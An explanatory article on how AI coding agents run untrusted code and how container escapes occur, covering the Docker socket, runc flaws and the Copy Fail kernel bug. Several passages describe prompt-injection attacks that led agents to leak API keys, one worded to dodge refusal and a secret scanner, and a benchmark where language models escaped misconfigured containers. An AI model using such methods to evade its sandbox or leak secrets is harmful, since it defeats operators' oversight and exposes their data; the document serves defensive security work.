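# Container escape and host-kernel isolation for AI coding agents that build and test code

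## How coding agents come to run untrusted code, and what a container shares with its host

An AI coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands on a computer. Developers give the agent a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and it repeatedly runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. Most such tasks involve building a project and running its tests, so the agent executes a lot of code that neither it nor the developer has read.

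Operators often confine that code in a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. The processes still use the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the container. This host kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Container escape occurs when code inside a container gains unauthorized access to the host or to other workloads. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for macOS, gives an anecdotal estimate that most users of coding agents run no sandbox at all. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands typically have all the permissions of the developer's account.

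### One repair job, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a mostly Python repository with one module written in C. The agent has to clone the repository, install its dependencies, compile the C module and run the tests.

Cloning a repository is the least risky step, because an ordinary clone runs none of the repository's code unless Git itself has a flaw. Git, the version-control program, opens a network connection, receives the files and writes them to disk through system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. The agent will then read some of the cloned text, including the README, code comments, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md that coding agents load automatically.

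Strangers' code first runs when the agent installs a project's dependencies. Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is a prebuilt archive, which the installer, pip, mostly just unpacks. A source distribution has to be built on the user's machine, and the package's author decides how. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the package's build requirements there, and then calls a "build backend" that the package specifies. The backend produces a wheel, and may compile C or C++ code in the process. Older packages supply a script named setup.py, which *Use “pip install” safely* notes can contain arbitrary Python code. A default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", according to pip's *Secure installs*. By the time the install command finishes, code from any direct or indirect dependency may have started processes,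 read files and opened network connections on the machine.

The temporary build environment that the documentation calls "isolated" keeps build-time Python libraries from conflicting with the ones the user has installed, but it is not a security sandbox. The backend runs as an ordinary process with the agent's permissions.

Most Python malware has run from setup.py in source distributions, according to Veracode's *Modern Python Build Hooks*, and newer build backends such as those of Hatch and PDM have hooks that attackers can use the same way. Users can tell pip to check every download against a known hash and to refuse source distributions. Refusing them removes the build step, but packages without a wheel no longer install. Code inside a wheel still runs when a test imports it.

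A build script from the repository then compiles the C module. It starts the compiler, which reads source files and headers, requests memory, starts other programs such as the linker, and writes the result to disk. Most of the code that runs in this step is the compiler's own, but GCC, the usual C compiler on Linux, also accepts plugins. GCC's *Loading Plugins* explains that a plugin is a shared library specified by a command-line option, which GCC loads and calls at fixed points during compilation. Each plugin has an initialization function, which GCC's *Plugin API* specifies. Anyone who controls the build settings and can supply a plugin can therefore run code inside the compiler process, before the program being compiled has started.

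The test run executes the repository's test files and their helper scripts, the application, the dependencies, the freshly compiled C module, and the agent's latest attempt at a fix. Test suites routinely start servers, open sockets, create temporary files and launch child processes, so they use a wide range of kernel features. The C module can make system calls directly, so restrictions inside the Python interpreter would not contain it. The agent repeats the test run until the test passes.

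Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how the user's task affects the risk of data theft. They planted data-stealing code in 20 real repositories and ran OpenAI's Codex agent, with the GPT-5.4 model, 1,920 times across four kinds of task. The planted code sent out a secret in 45.5% of runs where the user asked the agent to run the tests, compared with 24.9% for setting up the environment, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The agent tended to treat configuration files as something to audit and test files as infrastructure to execute. In a further breakdown, agents warned the user in 30.9% of set-up runs and only 8.2% of test runs. Repairing a failing test mixes these tasks, so none of the four rates applies to it directly. The agent could also act without approval in the experiment, which not every user allows.

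### Where harmful code comes from

The model can cause damage without an attacker. It may delete the wrong directory, or make up a plausible package name and try to install it with pip. *SideKernel* lists malware delivered through such hallucinated package names among the risks of coding agents. An attacker who registers the invented name in advance controls what the agent installs. A model may also have aims that its users don't want, which someone may have planted. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead to remote code execution.

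A malicious dependency can cause harm even if the model behaves perfectly. The package's code runs when pip builds it or a test imports it, so the model's judgment matters only if the agent happens to inspect the package first. Even popular packages can become malicious, since an attacker can take over a maintainer's account. Zhu and colleagues cite the JavaScript library axios, where malicious versions installed a remote-access trojan.

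Prompt injection works through the agent instead. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in a bug report can act as a command. On June 5, Microsoft (2026) published research on prompt injection in build pipelines, the automated jobs that a code-hosting service runs when someone opens an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Microsoft targeted Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub's pipelines.

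Microsoft's researchers set up a lab workflow that people without write access to the repository could trigger. They gave the agent a malicious instruction of the kind that can arrive in an issue, a pull request description or a comment. Anthropic had provided a Linux sandbox for the agent's shell commands and removed secrets from their environment, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in the main process, where the secrets remained. The injected instruction led the agent to read the workflow's Anthropic API key with this tool. It was worded so that the model didn't refuse and GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials didn't detect the key. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 by blocking the tool's access to a set of sensitive files. The researchers had started looking after they saw injection attempts in public repositories that used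 several vendors' agents, but they demonstrated the key theft only in the lab.

In that test, the agent used a tool it had permission to use on a secret that was already inside the isolation boundary, so no container escape was involved. GitHub usually runs these jobs in temporary virtual machines, and stronger isolation would still have left the key within the agent's reach. Microsoft's main advice is therefore that a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and a way to change things or communicate with the outside.

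Other researchers have found the same weakness elsewhere. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that an invisible comment in a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's development platform, could steer a reviewer's agent. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026), the agent used the reviewer's permissions to read a confidential page in another project and posted it where the attacker could see it. The demonstration required an agent that could run its tools without asking. In *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios against live GitHub workflows built on agents from four providers, and at least one high-severity attack succeeded against each provider. In the worst cases, an outsider adds an instruction file to a pull request, and the agent reviewing the request loads it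 as trusted guidance from the project. These results apply to the configurations tested, and for Google's Gemini the researchers had changed the workflow's trigger so that outside contributions ran with access to secrets.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the hidden comments were removed. These results are only partly reassuring, because the search left out visible instructions and the attackers chose their targets deliberately. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a maintainer's own triage, review or pipeline agent, and one was hidden in a bug report to Google's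 Gemini CLI project, with instructions to expose the workflow's access token.

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, security rules in the prompt made the agent raise more alarms but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because it raised them after the planted code had already run. Containment does not depend on anyone recognizing the attack. Code has to make system calls to affect files or the network, whether it came from a model's mistake, a poisoned package or a hijacked agent, and an operator can restrict what those calls achieve.

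### What a container restricts

An ordinary program cannot access the disk or the network card directly. To open a file, it puts a system call's number and arguments into processor registers and executes a special instruction. The processor switches to a privileged mode and jumps into the kernel, which checks permissions, does the work and returns a result. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of kernel code, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's survey of sandboxing methods. The kernel's attack surface is the part of that code that untrusted input can reach.

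Linux has no single built-in thing that is a container. A program known as a container runtime, usually runc, assembles one out of separate kernel features and then starts the requested command inside it. For the repair job above, the features do the following:

- Namespaces limit what a process can see. There are eight types, covering process numbers, mounted file systems, network interfaces, user identities, the hostname, channels between processes, the cgroup hierarchy and system clocks. The test suite sees its own process list and its own file tree, and a user namespace can make it "root" inside the container while it has no special rights outside.
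- Cgroups (control groups) limit how much a process can use: processor time, memory, disk traffic, number of processes. A test that loops forever and keeps allocating memory hits a ceiling before it starves the machine.
- Capabilities split the powers of the root user into separate permissions, such as changing network settings or loading kernel modules. A container usually starts with a small set of them, so an install script that runs as root in the container still cannot mount a disk.
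- Seccomp filters system calls. Docker, the best-known container tool, applies a default filter that blocks around 40 to 50 of them and leaves some 300 open.
- Linux security modules check operations against a policy inside the kernel. AppArmor and SELinux let an administrator deny a container access to particular files even where ordinary file permissions would allow it; Landlock lets a program restrict its own access.

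All five are implemented in the host kernel, and they constrain a process only as long as that kernel works correctly. The mount namespace hides the host's files from the C module in the example, but when the module opens a file or a socket, the request runs through the same kernel code that serves the host and every other container. If a bug in that code lets the module overwrite kernel memory, the module may be able to alter the records that define its namespaces and permissions. Seccomp helps only if reaching the bug requires a blocked call, and it has to permit many calls for builds and tests to work.

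The features also differ in how much they help against an attack. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a review of cloud security, cites an earlier study in which 56.82% of 88 common vulnerabilities could breach containers with default settings. In that study, capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control (which AppArmor and SELinux enforce) prevented privilege escalation better than namespaces and cgroups did. The percentage applies to the kernels and default settings of that time. The ranking is less likely to be out of date, because a refused system call never reaches the kernel code that would carry it out, while a namespace lets the call through and only changes what the process sees.

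Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own guest kernel, which handles the test suite's system calls. An attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel gains control of only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs a second flaw in either the host's virtualization support or the program that emulates the machine's devices, both of which have far less code than a full kernel. Virtual machines use extra memory and take longer to start, but microVMs such as Firecracker keep this overhead low by leaving out most devices. gVisor, which falls between a container and a virtual machine, handles the sandbox's system calls in an ordinary program that makes only a limited set of calls to the host kernel.

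A separate kernel does not stop data from leaving over the network. In July 2026, Red Hat, which sells a product that runs containers in virtual machines, tested a command that sent a container's environment variables to another machine. The testers ran the command directly, with no model involved, and it succeeded from inside a virtual machine without a network filter. The same kind of virtual machine did confine an exploit of the kernel flaw Copy Fail, which crossed between ordinary containers.

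### How code gets out of a container

The main causes of container escapes are access that the operator's configuration grants, flaws in the container runtime, and flaws in the kernel. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) lists examples of each, including a misconfigured Docker socket and kernel-level exploits. What the attacker gains and what the operator has to fix depend on the cause.

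An attacker can escape a container through its configuration without exploiting a bug. Docker's background service accepts commands through a socket on the host, and an operator who wants an agent to build container images may make that socket available inside the agent's container. Code in the container can then create new containers with any access to the host, which usually amounts to administrator rights over the machine. Mounting a host directory into the container exposes less. The attacker can read the files in that directory, and change them if the mount is writable. Privileged mode removes the seccomp filter, the capability restrictions and the isolation from the host's devices, which leaves very little to stop an attacker from taking full control. Only the operator can fix these problems, by removing the access.

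A container runtime works on both sides of the boundary between container and host, generally with root privileges on the host, so a flaw in it can open a path to the host while a container is being set up or entered. In January 2024 engineers disclosed that runc had failed to close a reference to a host directory before handing control to the container (CVE-2024-21626). Code in the container could use the leftover reference to reach the host's file system, even though the container's mount namespace was intact. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* describes three more runc flaws from 2025 (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881), in which badly timed changes during mounting let a container write to protected paths on the host. Flaws like these give an attacker access to host files, and write access to the right file can lead to running commands as root. The attacker generally needs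 some influence over the container's image or start-up settings, which an agent can provide by building and starting containers from a stranger's repository. Updating the runtime fixes these flaws.

Escaping a container through a kernel flaw requires the least prior access. Code in a correctly configured container, under a correct runtime, can reach the faulty kernel code through a permitted system call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed security design for agents on the orchestrator Kubernetes, treats a single kernel vulnerability as sufficient for escape and recommends gVisor or lightweight virtual machines for agents that execute generated code. Some kernel flaws do allow escape, but many only crash the machine or leak a little memory. In the worst case, the attacker controls the host kernel, and with it every file on the machine, the memory of every other container,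 and any credentials the machine holds for the rest of a cluster. Operators have to patch the kernel on each host, or disable the faulty component where they can. Rebuilding the container images does not help, because an image does not contain a kernel.

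## The Docker socket, host mounts and privileged mode

Many projects run their tests against a real database. The test suite uses Docker to start a PostgreSQL container, waits until the database accepts connections, runs the tests and deletes the container. This is easy on a developer's own machine, but an agent working inside a container normally has no access to Docker.

The `docker` command sends requests through the socket to the Docker daemon, a background service that downloads images and calls runc to start containers. According to Docker, the daemon needs root privileges unless the operator chooses "rootless" mode. An agent that can use Docker therefore controls a daemon, and what the agent can do to the host depends on where that daemon runs and with whose permissions.

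Sometimes the agent doesn't need access to a Docker daemon. An operator who knows which database the tests use can start it beforehand and give the agent only its network address. But many test suites create and delete containers as they run, so they need a daemon.

### Four ways to provide a daemon

| Arrangement | Agent's authority over the host | What the tests gain | What the tests lose |
|---|---|---|---|
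| Host's Docker socket | Root, and control of every container on the machine | The host's downloaded images, almost all Docker features | Separation from other people's containers |
| Nested daemon in privileged mode | Close to root | A daemon of their own | The host's downloaded images |
| Rootless daemon | The same as the account that runs the daemon | A daemon without root | Some network features and speed, AppArmor |
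| Daemon in a virtual machine | Only what the operator shares with the machine | A daemon of their own with all its features | Memory, disk space, start-up time |

Mounting the host's Docker socket into the agent's container takes one line of configuration and gives the agent administrator rights on the host. Docker warns that the daemon can share the host's root directory with a new container, which can then change any file on the host. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the socket file and doesn't limit the requests sent through it.

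An early version of Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, had an option to mount the Docker socket. In *Advanced configurations*, Docker told users to choose it only if they "fully trust the code the agent is working with". Code freshly installed from a public package index rarely meets that condition. Anthropic similarly warns that allowing the Docker socket through Claude Code's sandbox effectively grants access to the host. Even without an attacker, an agent that shares the host's daemon can see every container on the host, so a clean-up script that deletes all containers will delete other people's too.

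A nested daemon, or "Docker-in-Docker", runs inside a container and manages only the containers it has started. It has to mount file systems to create them, but Docker's default seccomp profile blocks mounting. Operators usually get around this by running the outer container in privileged mode, which removes the seccomp filter and most other restrictions. Privileged mode also exposes more of /proc, a directory where the kernel presents its state and settings as files. The runtime normally covers, or "masks", the sensitive files there, but Red Hat shows that it does not mask them in a privileged container.

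The nested daemon prevents accidents like the one with the clean-up script, but it does little to stop an attacker. Running the agent in a separate, unprivileged container adds little protection, because the agent can still ask the daemon for a new container with the daemon's own access. Using the UK AI Security Institute's SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that language models reliably escaped from containers with common misconfigurations. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the benchmark's public tasks.

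Rootless mode runs the Docker daemon without root privileges. The daemon and its containers run inside a user namespace, according to Docker's *Rootless mode*. Rootless Containers' *User Namespaces* explains that the root user there has no real power over other users' files and processes. But it has all the power of the account that started the daemon, because the host treats them as the same user, according to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*. If a developer starts the daemon from their everyday account, code that controls the daemon can read and change their SSH keys and all their other projects. Starting it from a separate account that owns only the agent's work avoids this.

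The tests lose some features in rootless mode. Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists AppArmor, overlay networks (which connect containers on several machines) and saved container states as unsupported. Network traffic is generally slower, and ports below 1024 need extra configuration. Most of these limits don't matter for a database test. PostgreSQL, for example, listens on port 5432. But before Docker Engine 29.5, a test suite running on the host could not connect to the database container's own address and had to use a published port.

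Resource limits may matter more to the operator. According to Docker's *Tips*, rootless mode ignores Docker's limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes unless the host runs both systemd and cgroups v2. On other hosts, a runaway test could use up the machine's memory. According to the same page, a rootless daemon inside an ordinary Docker container still needs privileged mode, so the outer container loses its seccomp filter, AppArmor profile and masks.

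In a virtual machine, the agent can be root and use Docker freely without gaining any authority over the host, apart from the directories and network connections that the operator shares. Each agent needs an extra kernel and an extra daemon. The current version of Docker Sandboxes works this way, and Docker's *Architecture* says that its machines do not share images, so each new one has to download PostgreSQL again. Docker has a commercial interest in this design, but its argument applies to any virtual machine with a private daemon. Where virtual machines are unavailable, a rootless daemon under a separate account is a reasonable second choice, though its containers still use the host kernel.

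### Which directories a build needs

A writable host directory can defeat isolation without a flaw in any software. Code in the container writes a file, and later a program on the host runs that file with the developer's permissions. Neither a seccomp filter nor a separate kernel prevents this, because the container is allowed to write the file and the developer's tools are working normally.

Project directories contain many files that tools run automatically, including build scripts, editor tasks and Git hooks. A hook is a script that Git runs at certain moments, such as when the developer makes a commit. Hooks usually sit in the repository's hidden .git directory, so `git diff` does not show changes to them. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes how its writer, a member of the company's Captains programme for expert users, let Claude Code rewrite hundreds of files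 on a blog. The writer checked that the site worked, but never looked at the hooks or read every script before running it. The post promotes Docker Sandboxes, but acknowledges that a virtual machine does not solve this problem and recommends reviewing an agent's files as if a stranger had contributed them.

Operators can reduce the risk by sharing less of the host with the container. A build needs to read source code, store downloaded packages and save its results, but none of this requires write access to the developer's working directory.

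The operator can mount the source repository read-only and let the agent work on a private copy, which Docker Sandboxes offers as an option. The developer then fetches the agent's commits with Git, which does not transfer hooks. A changed build script or test file can still do harm if the developer runs it without reading it. The read-only mount may also expose files that Git does not track, such as a local password file, so it is better to mount a fresh clone than the developer's own directory.

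A package cache saves time because the agent doesn't have to download and build the same dependencies in every session. Docker's examples mount the developer's own pip and Go caches with write access. This is risky because pip keeps packages it has built and can reuse them later. Malicious code in the agent's container could alter a cached package, which the developer's next install would then put on the host. The operator can give each agent its own cache, which means repeating some downloads, or have a trusted job fill a shared cache that agents can only read.

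The results can go into a dedicated, empty directory. Test reports and compiled packages are safe to copy out of it as data, but a compiled package is still untrusted code when someone installs it.

Home directories and credentials should stay out of the container. Docker's examples include a read-only mount of the directory where Amazon's command-line tools keep their settings and often their access keys. The agent can't change the keys through a read-only mount, but code in the container can still read them and send them elsewhere. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises adding directories only when the agent needs them, because each one widens what it can read or change. The same caution applies to host mounts in a Kubernetes cluster, where the host is a node that other people's containers may share.

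Shared directories also make user namespaces harder to use. Docker can map a container's root user to an unprivileged user on the host while the daemon keeps running as root. That unprivileged user may not be able to write to the developer's project. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* recommends avoiding such mounts, and a private copy of the source code makes them unnecessary.

### Flaws in runc

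An operator who keeps the Docker socket away from the agent, avoids privileged mode and mounts nothing from the host still relies on runc to set up each container correctly. On November 5, 2025, Aleksa Sarai, one of runc's maintainers, published the details of that year's three runc escape flaws in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. The flaws exposed protected files in /proc. Some of these files control settings for the whole machine, so writing to them can crash the host or lead to a full escape.

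CVE-2025-31133 was a flaw in how runc masks sensitive files. runc covers each file with the container's /dev/null, a device that discards anything written to it, but did not sufficiently check that it was really /dev/null. A substitute could give the container write access to a protected file. CVE-2025-52565 was a similar missing check in the code that sets up the container's console.

CVE-2025-52881 was a flaw in how runc writes to /proc. When runc starts a container, it writes a label there that sets which AppArmor or SELinux policy applies. Runc checked that the destination was a real /proc file, but not that it was the right one. The container could therefore start without its policy, or the write could change a dangerous setting.

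CVE-2025-52565 affected runc versions from 1.0.0-rc3 onwards, and the other two affected all known versions. The project fixed all three in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, with more than 20 patches.

All the attacks depend on starting a container with custom mounts, so code in a running container cannot use these flaws unless it can influence how another container starts. Sarai notes that people are not exposed if they run no untrusted images, including images they build themselves. A Dockerfile, which lists the instructions for building an image, can also specify custom mounts, and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker showed that attackers could exploit the flaws this way. An ordinary Docker build command is enough to exploit one of them, according to *CVE-2025-52881* in OSV's public vulnerability database. If an agent sends a stranger's Dockerfile to a separate build service, the attack would hit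 that service's machine.

User namespaces reduced the harm where operators had turned them on. The kernel applies ordinary file permissions to /proc, so a container's root user who is not root on the host cannot write to the protected files, even if runc exposes them. That blocks the escapes through CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565. In CVE-2025-52881, runc itself writes to the files with its own privileges, so Sarai recommends rootless containers, where runc has fewer privileges and most of the misdirected writes fail. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) also lists user namespaces as a mitigation. Docker supports them but leaves them off by default.

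Linux security modules helped less. Docker's default AppArmor profile blocks attacks on CVE-2025-31133 but not on CVE-2025-52565. SELinux's default policy should stop CVE-2025-52565 but not CVE-2025-31133. An attacker who combines either flaw with CVE-2025-52881 can get past both modules.

These mistakes are easy to make, and Sarai believed that two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure and do not count escapes from these containers as security flaws. CVE-2025-52881 was a variant of a flaw from 2019. The runc developers knew that their earlier fix was limited and were working on a more thorough one when researchers reported the new attack.

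Researchers had already disclosed CVE-2024-21626, the runc flaw with the leftover directory reference, in January 2024, alongside several flaws in BuildKit, the component that builds images for Docker. A malicious Dockerfile could exploit the runc flaw and some of the BuildKit flaws to reach the host during a build, before anyone had started the finished image. A milder runc flaw followed in 2026. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Opencontainers/Runc package*, a malicious image could make runc delete certain files or create certain links on the host, although not under Docker.

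The damage from a runtime flaw depends on which daemon started the container. With the host's usual daemon, runc runs as root, so an escape can take over the machine. With a rootless daemon, the attacker gets the permissions of the account that runs it and would need another flaw to become root. If the daemon runs inside a virtual machine, the attacker becomes root in the guest, where the agent may already have been root.

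## Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that crossed containers

On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel. It let code in one container alter programs that other containers were using, through memory that the kernel shares between them. Unlike the runc flaws, it did not require influence over how a container starts.

### The page cache

Reading from a disk is much slower than reading from memory, so the kernel keeps recently used file contents in memory, in the page cache. Pages are the fixed-size blocks into which the kernel divides memory. Another process that opens the same file gets the cached copy. When a process with write permission changes the file, the kernel changes the cached page, marks it "dirty" and later writes it to disk.

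Containers share cached pages because of how Docker stores images. An image is a stack of read-only layers, such as a basic Debian system, then Python, then a project's tools. According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, many containers can use one image, each with its own thin writable layer. The first time a container writes to a file from the image, the storage driver copies the file into that container's layer and changes only the copy. An install script that replaces a system library in one agent's container therefore does not affect the others.

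Containers started from the same image read the same files on the host and share one page cache entry for each file. When a container writes to a file, it first gets its own copy. Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver* recommends this sharing for hosts with many containers because it saves memory. Fleets of coding agents benefit a lot, since operators often start every sandbox from the same image. But the sharing is safe only if every change to a file triggers the copy, and Copy Fail bypassed that step.

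### What the flaw allowed

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a flaw in algif_aead, a kernel module that encrypts data for ordinary programs. Programs reach the module through a special type of socket, AF_ALG. In 2017 the kernel's developers made the module faster by letting it use the same memory for input and output. According to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), when the input came from a file, the file's cached pages could become writable. A program with permission only to read a file could then overwrite it in memory, four bytes at a time.

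The kernel did not mark these pages as dirty, so the file on disk stayed the same and on-disk integrity checks missed the change. Every process that used the file got the altered version until those pages left memory. An attacker could become root by altering a program that runs with root privileges no matter who starts it.

Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found the flaw using Xint Code, an AI system for auditing source code. The scan of the kernel's cryptography code took about an hour. The flaw affected Linux kernels from version 4.14, released in 2017, until the fix. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* lists successful tests on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, RHEL 10.1 and SUSE 16. The attack is unusually reliable because it does not depend on lucky timing or on details of a particular kernel version. According to the security firm Averlon, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added Copy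 Fail to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

An attacker in a container needed to run code, read a file and open an AF_ALG socket. Coding agents routinely run strangers' code, and any container can read the files in its own image. Docker's default security profiles allowed AF_ALG sockets at the time, and Docker (2026) confirms that the attack worked with a default container's privileges. Xint Code put build runners and agent sandboxes among the systems to patch first.

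Besides gaining root access inside the container, an attacker could alter a program in a shared image layer. Other containers would then run the altered version with access to their own source code and secrets. It is less clear whether the attacker could also take over the host. Xint Code claims that a container can compromise a Kubernetes node "with the right primitives", and the University of Toronto describes the flaw as a container escape. To reach the host, the attacker would need either another weakness or for the host to run a file that the container can read. A Red Hat employee who attacked a container on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, became root inside it almost immediately but could not reach the host. Red Hat (2026) still warned customers that their default controls probably didn't stop the exploit.

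### Docker's seccomp rule and its replacement

The kernel's developers committed a fix on April 1, four weeks before the disclosure. But most users get their kernel from a Linux distribution, which has to add the fix to its own versions. According to Docker, most distributions had no fixed kernel ready on April 29. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting center, told users of its cloud that patches were not yet available for the operating systems it supported. After installing a fixed kernel, an operator also has to reboot the host, which interrupts everything running on it.

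Docker could act sooner because it sets the default restrictions on its containers. On May 1 it released Docker Engine 29.4.2, with a seccomp profile that blocked AF_ALG sockets. Programs usually open a socket with the `socket` system call, whose first argument is a number for the kind of socket. This number is in a processor register, where a seccomp filter can read it and compare it with the forbidden value.

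Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which 32-bit programs use to open sockets, connect them and perform several other operations. Its registers contain the operation's number and the memory address of its arguments. A seccomp filter can read the address but not the memory it points to, so it cannot distinguish a request for an AF_ALG socket from one for an ordinary network connection, and has to allow or forbid `socketcall` as a whole. On ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers, 64-bit programs can also make this call, so Docker could not solve the problem by treating 32-bit images separately.

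Docker blocked `socketcall`. Linux had offered 32-bit programs a newer alternative since version 4.3, and the engineers assumed that only old software still needed `socketcall`. But every 32-bit x86 program written in Go uses it, as do programs built with older versions of the standard C library. The update cut off networking for many of them, including SteamCMD, which installs game servers, and some Windows programs that run on Linux through Wine.

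Some users then weakened the protection to get their software working again. A forum post, *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*, recommended a custom profile that allowed both `socketcall` and AF_ALG sockets, which undid Docker's block. Docker's own workaround allowed only `socketcall`, but Docker warned in its release notes that containers using the workaround could still exploit the flaw.

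Docker 29.4.3, released on May 6, moved the main block on AF_ALG sockets to Linux security modules. AppArmor and SELinux check a request when the kernel creates the socket. By then the kernel has read the arguments, so the modules can block AF_ALG sockets whichever call the program used. Docker added a rule to its default AppArmor profile and supplied an SELinux policy. Docker also allowed `socketcall` again and kept the seccomp rule on `socket` as an extra layer.

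Docker says users are safe with either version 29.4.3 or a fixed kernel, but its own explanation shows exceptions. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, the older call still gives access to AF_ALG sockets. On hosts with SELinux, such as Fedora and RHEL, the new policy works only if the operator turns on SELinux support in Docker, which is off by default. Rootless Docker does not support AppArmor, so it presumably has the same gap on Ubuntu and Debian.

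Operators of these hosts could disable algif_aead until they had a fixed kernel. Xint Code expects this to cause no noticeable problems on most systems, but the workaround is effective only where the kernel loads algif_aead as a separate module.

The weakness in Docker's seccomp rules predated Copy Fail. The default profile already used the same kind of rule to block AF_VSOCK sockets, which can connect a container to virtual machines on the host. Docker did not close the `socketcall` route to those sockets until September 3, in version 29.8.0, again with AppArmor and SELinux rules.

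### What operators reported

Large operators needed weeks to patch everything. Two weeks after the disclosure, AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) listed the patch status of Amazon's cloud services. By then AWS also had to fix Dirty Frag, a related pair of flaws that became public on May 7.

| AWS service | Copy Fail fix | Dirty Frag fix |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Linux, an operating system | Released | Released |
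| Bottlerocket, an operating system for container hosts | Released | By May 19 |
| ECS and EKS, for managing containers | Released | By May 19 |
| Fargate, for containers on machines that AWS manages | By May 15 or 19, depending on version | By May 25 |
| EMR, for processing large datasets | By May 20 | By May 26 |
| SageMaker notebooks, for machine learning | On creation or restart after May 15 | On creation or restart after May 20 |

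The dates are AWS's plans, not confirmed completions. Customers who run their own ECS or EKS hosts had to install the updates themselves, so some machines may have remained vulnerable after an update was marked "Released". The bulletin does not state which services put several customers on one kernel, so a late date does not prove that customers could attack each other.

Daytona, which rents out sandboxes for AI agents, ran several customers' sandboxes on one kernel. Its *Security Update* (2026), published the day after the disclosure, reports that the company had been moving its hosts to a newer kernel but had not finished. Daytona's engineers tested the remaining hosts and found that code in one sandbox could alter cached files that other customers' sandboxes could see. They did not manage to escape to the host. Within 12 hours of the disclosure, Daytona had either patched each affected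 host or disabled the faulty module.

Meanwhile, Daytona stopped accepting new customers, so that an attacker could not simply sign up for a sandbox next to someone else's. It also replaced the credentials that its hosts use to contact its central service. The company found no sign of an attack in its logs, but this is its own assessment. An attack would have left less evidence than an ordinary break-in because it would not have changed the files on disk. According to Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, the competitor E2B was never exposed because of how its sandboxes are designed.

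GNOME, the Linux desktop project, runs its build jobs in rootless containers using Podman, an alternative to Docker. An engineer who works on the build machines reproduced this setup on a vulnerable Fedora system and ran the public exploit inside a container. According to dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), the exploit altered a program in the page cache and gave the attacker root inside the container. On the host, this "root" had only the powers of the ordinary account that ran Podman. The engineer had turned off seccomp to trace the exploit, so the filter did not affect this result.

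The engineer first concluded that the attack had no effect outside the container, but corrected this the next day because other containers started from the same image could still run the altered program. So a malicious build job could affect someone else's job without becoming root on the host. The attacker would need to know which images the other jobs used and which programs they ran, but this is not hard to find out for an open-source project with public build settings.

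The user namespace blocked the attempt to use root privileges on the host because the kernel checks the account behind each such request. It could not block the change to the page cache, because the flaw let a process write there without the usual check.

Separate rootless accounts may help with the remaining problem. Each cached page belongs to a particular file on the host, so two accounts that store their own copies of an image do not share its pages. The extra copies use more disk space and memory, and jobs under the same account can still affect each other.

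### Are containers still a security boundary?

The security firm Depthfirst recommends running untrusted code in microVMs instead of containers. It counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by September, more than 20 a day, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Depthfirst also says that distributions are slow to deliver fixes and that AI models can now turn a published bug into a working exploit with little effort.

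The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the number of ways out of a container. NanoVMs, which sells an alternative to containers, notes that the Linux kernel project has published far more CVEs since it began assigning its own CVE numbers. Many are for ordinary bugs that might affect security. For example, OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-53035* (2026) describes a bug that can make part of the kernel wait for itself forever, which Ubuntu rates as low severity. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-22976* (2026) describes a fault in network traffic scheduling code that makes the kernel try to use an invalid memory address. Faults like these typically crash or freeze a machine without giving an attacker control over the host.

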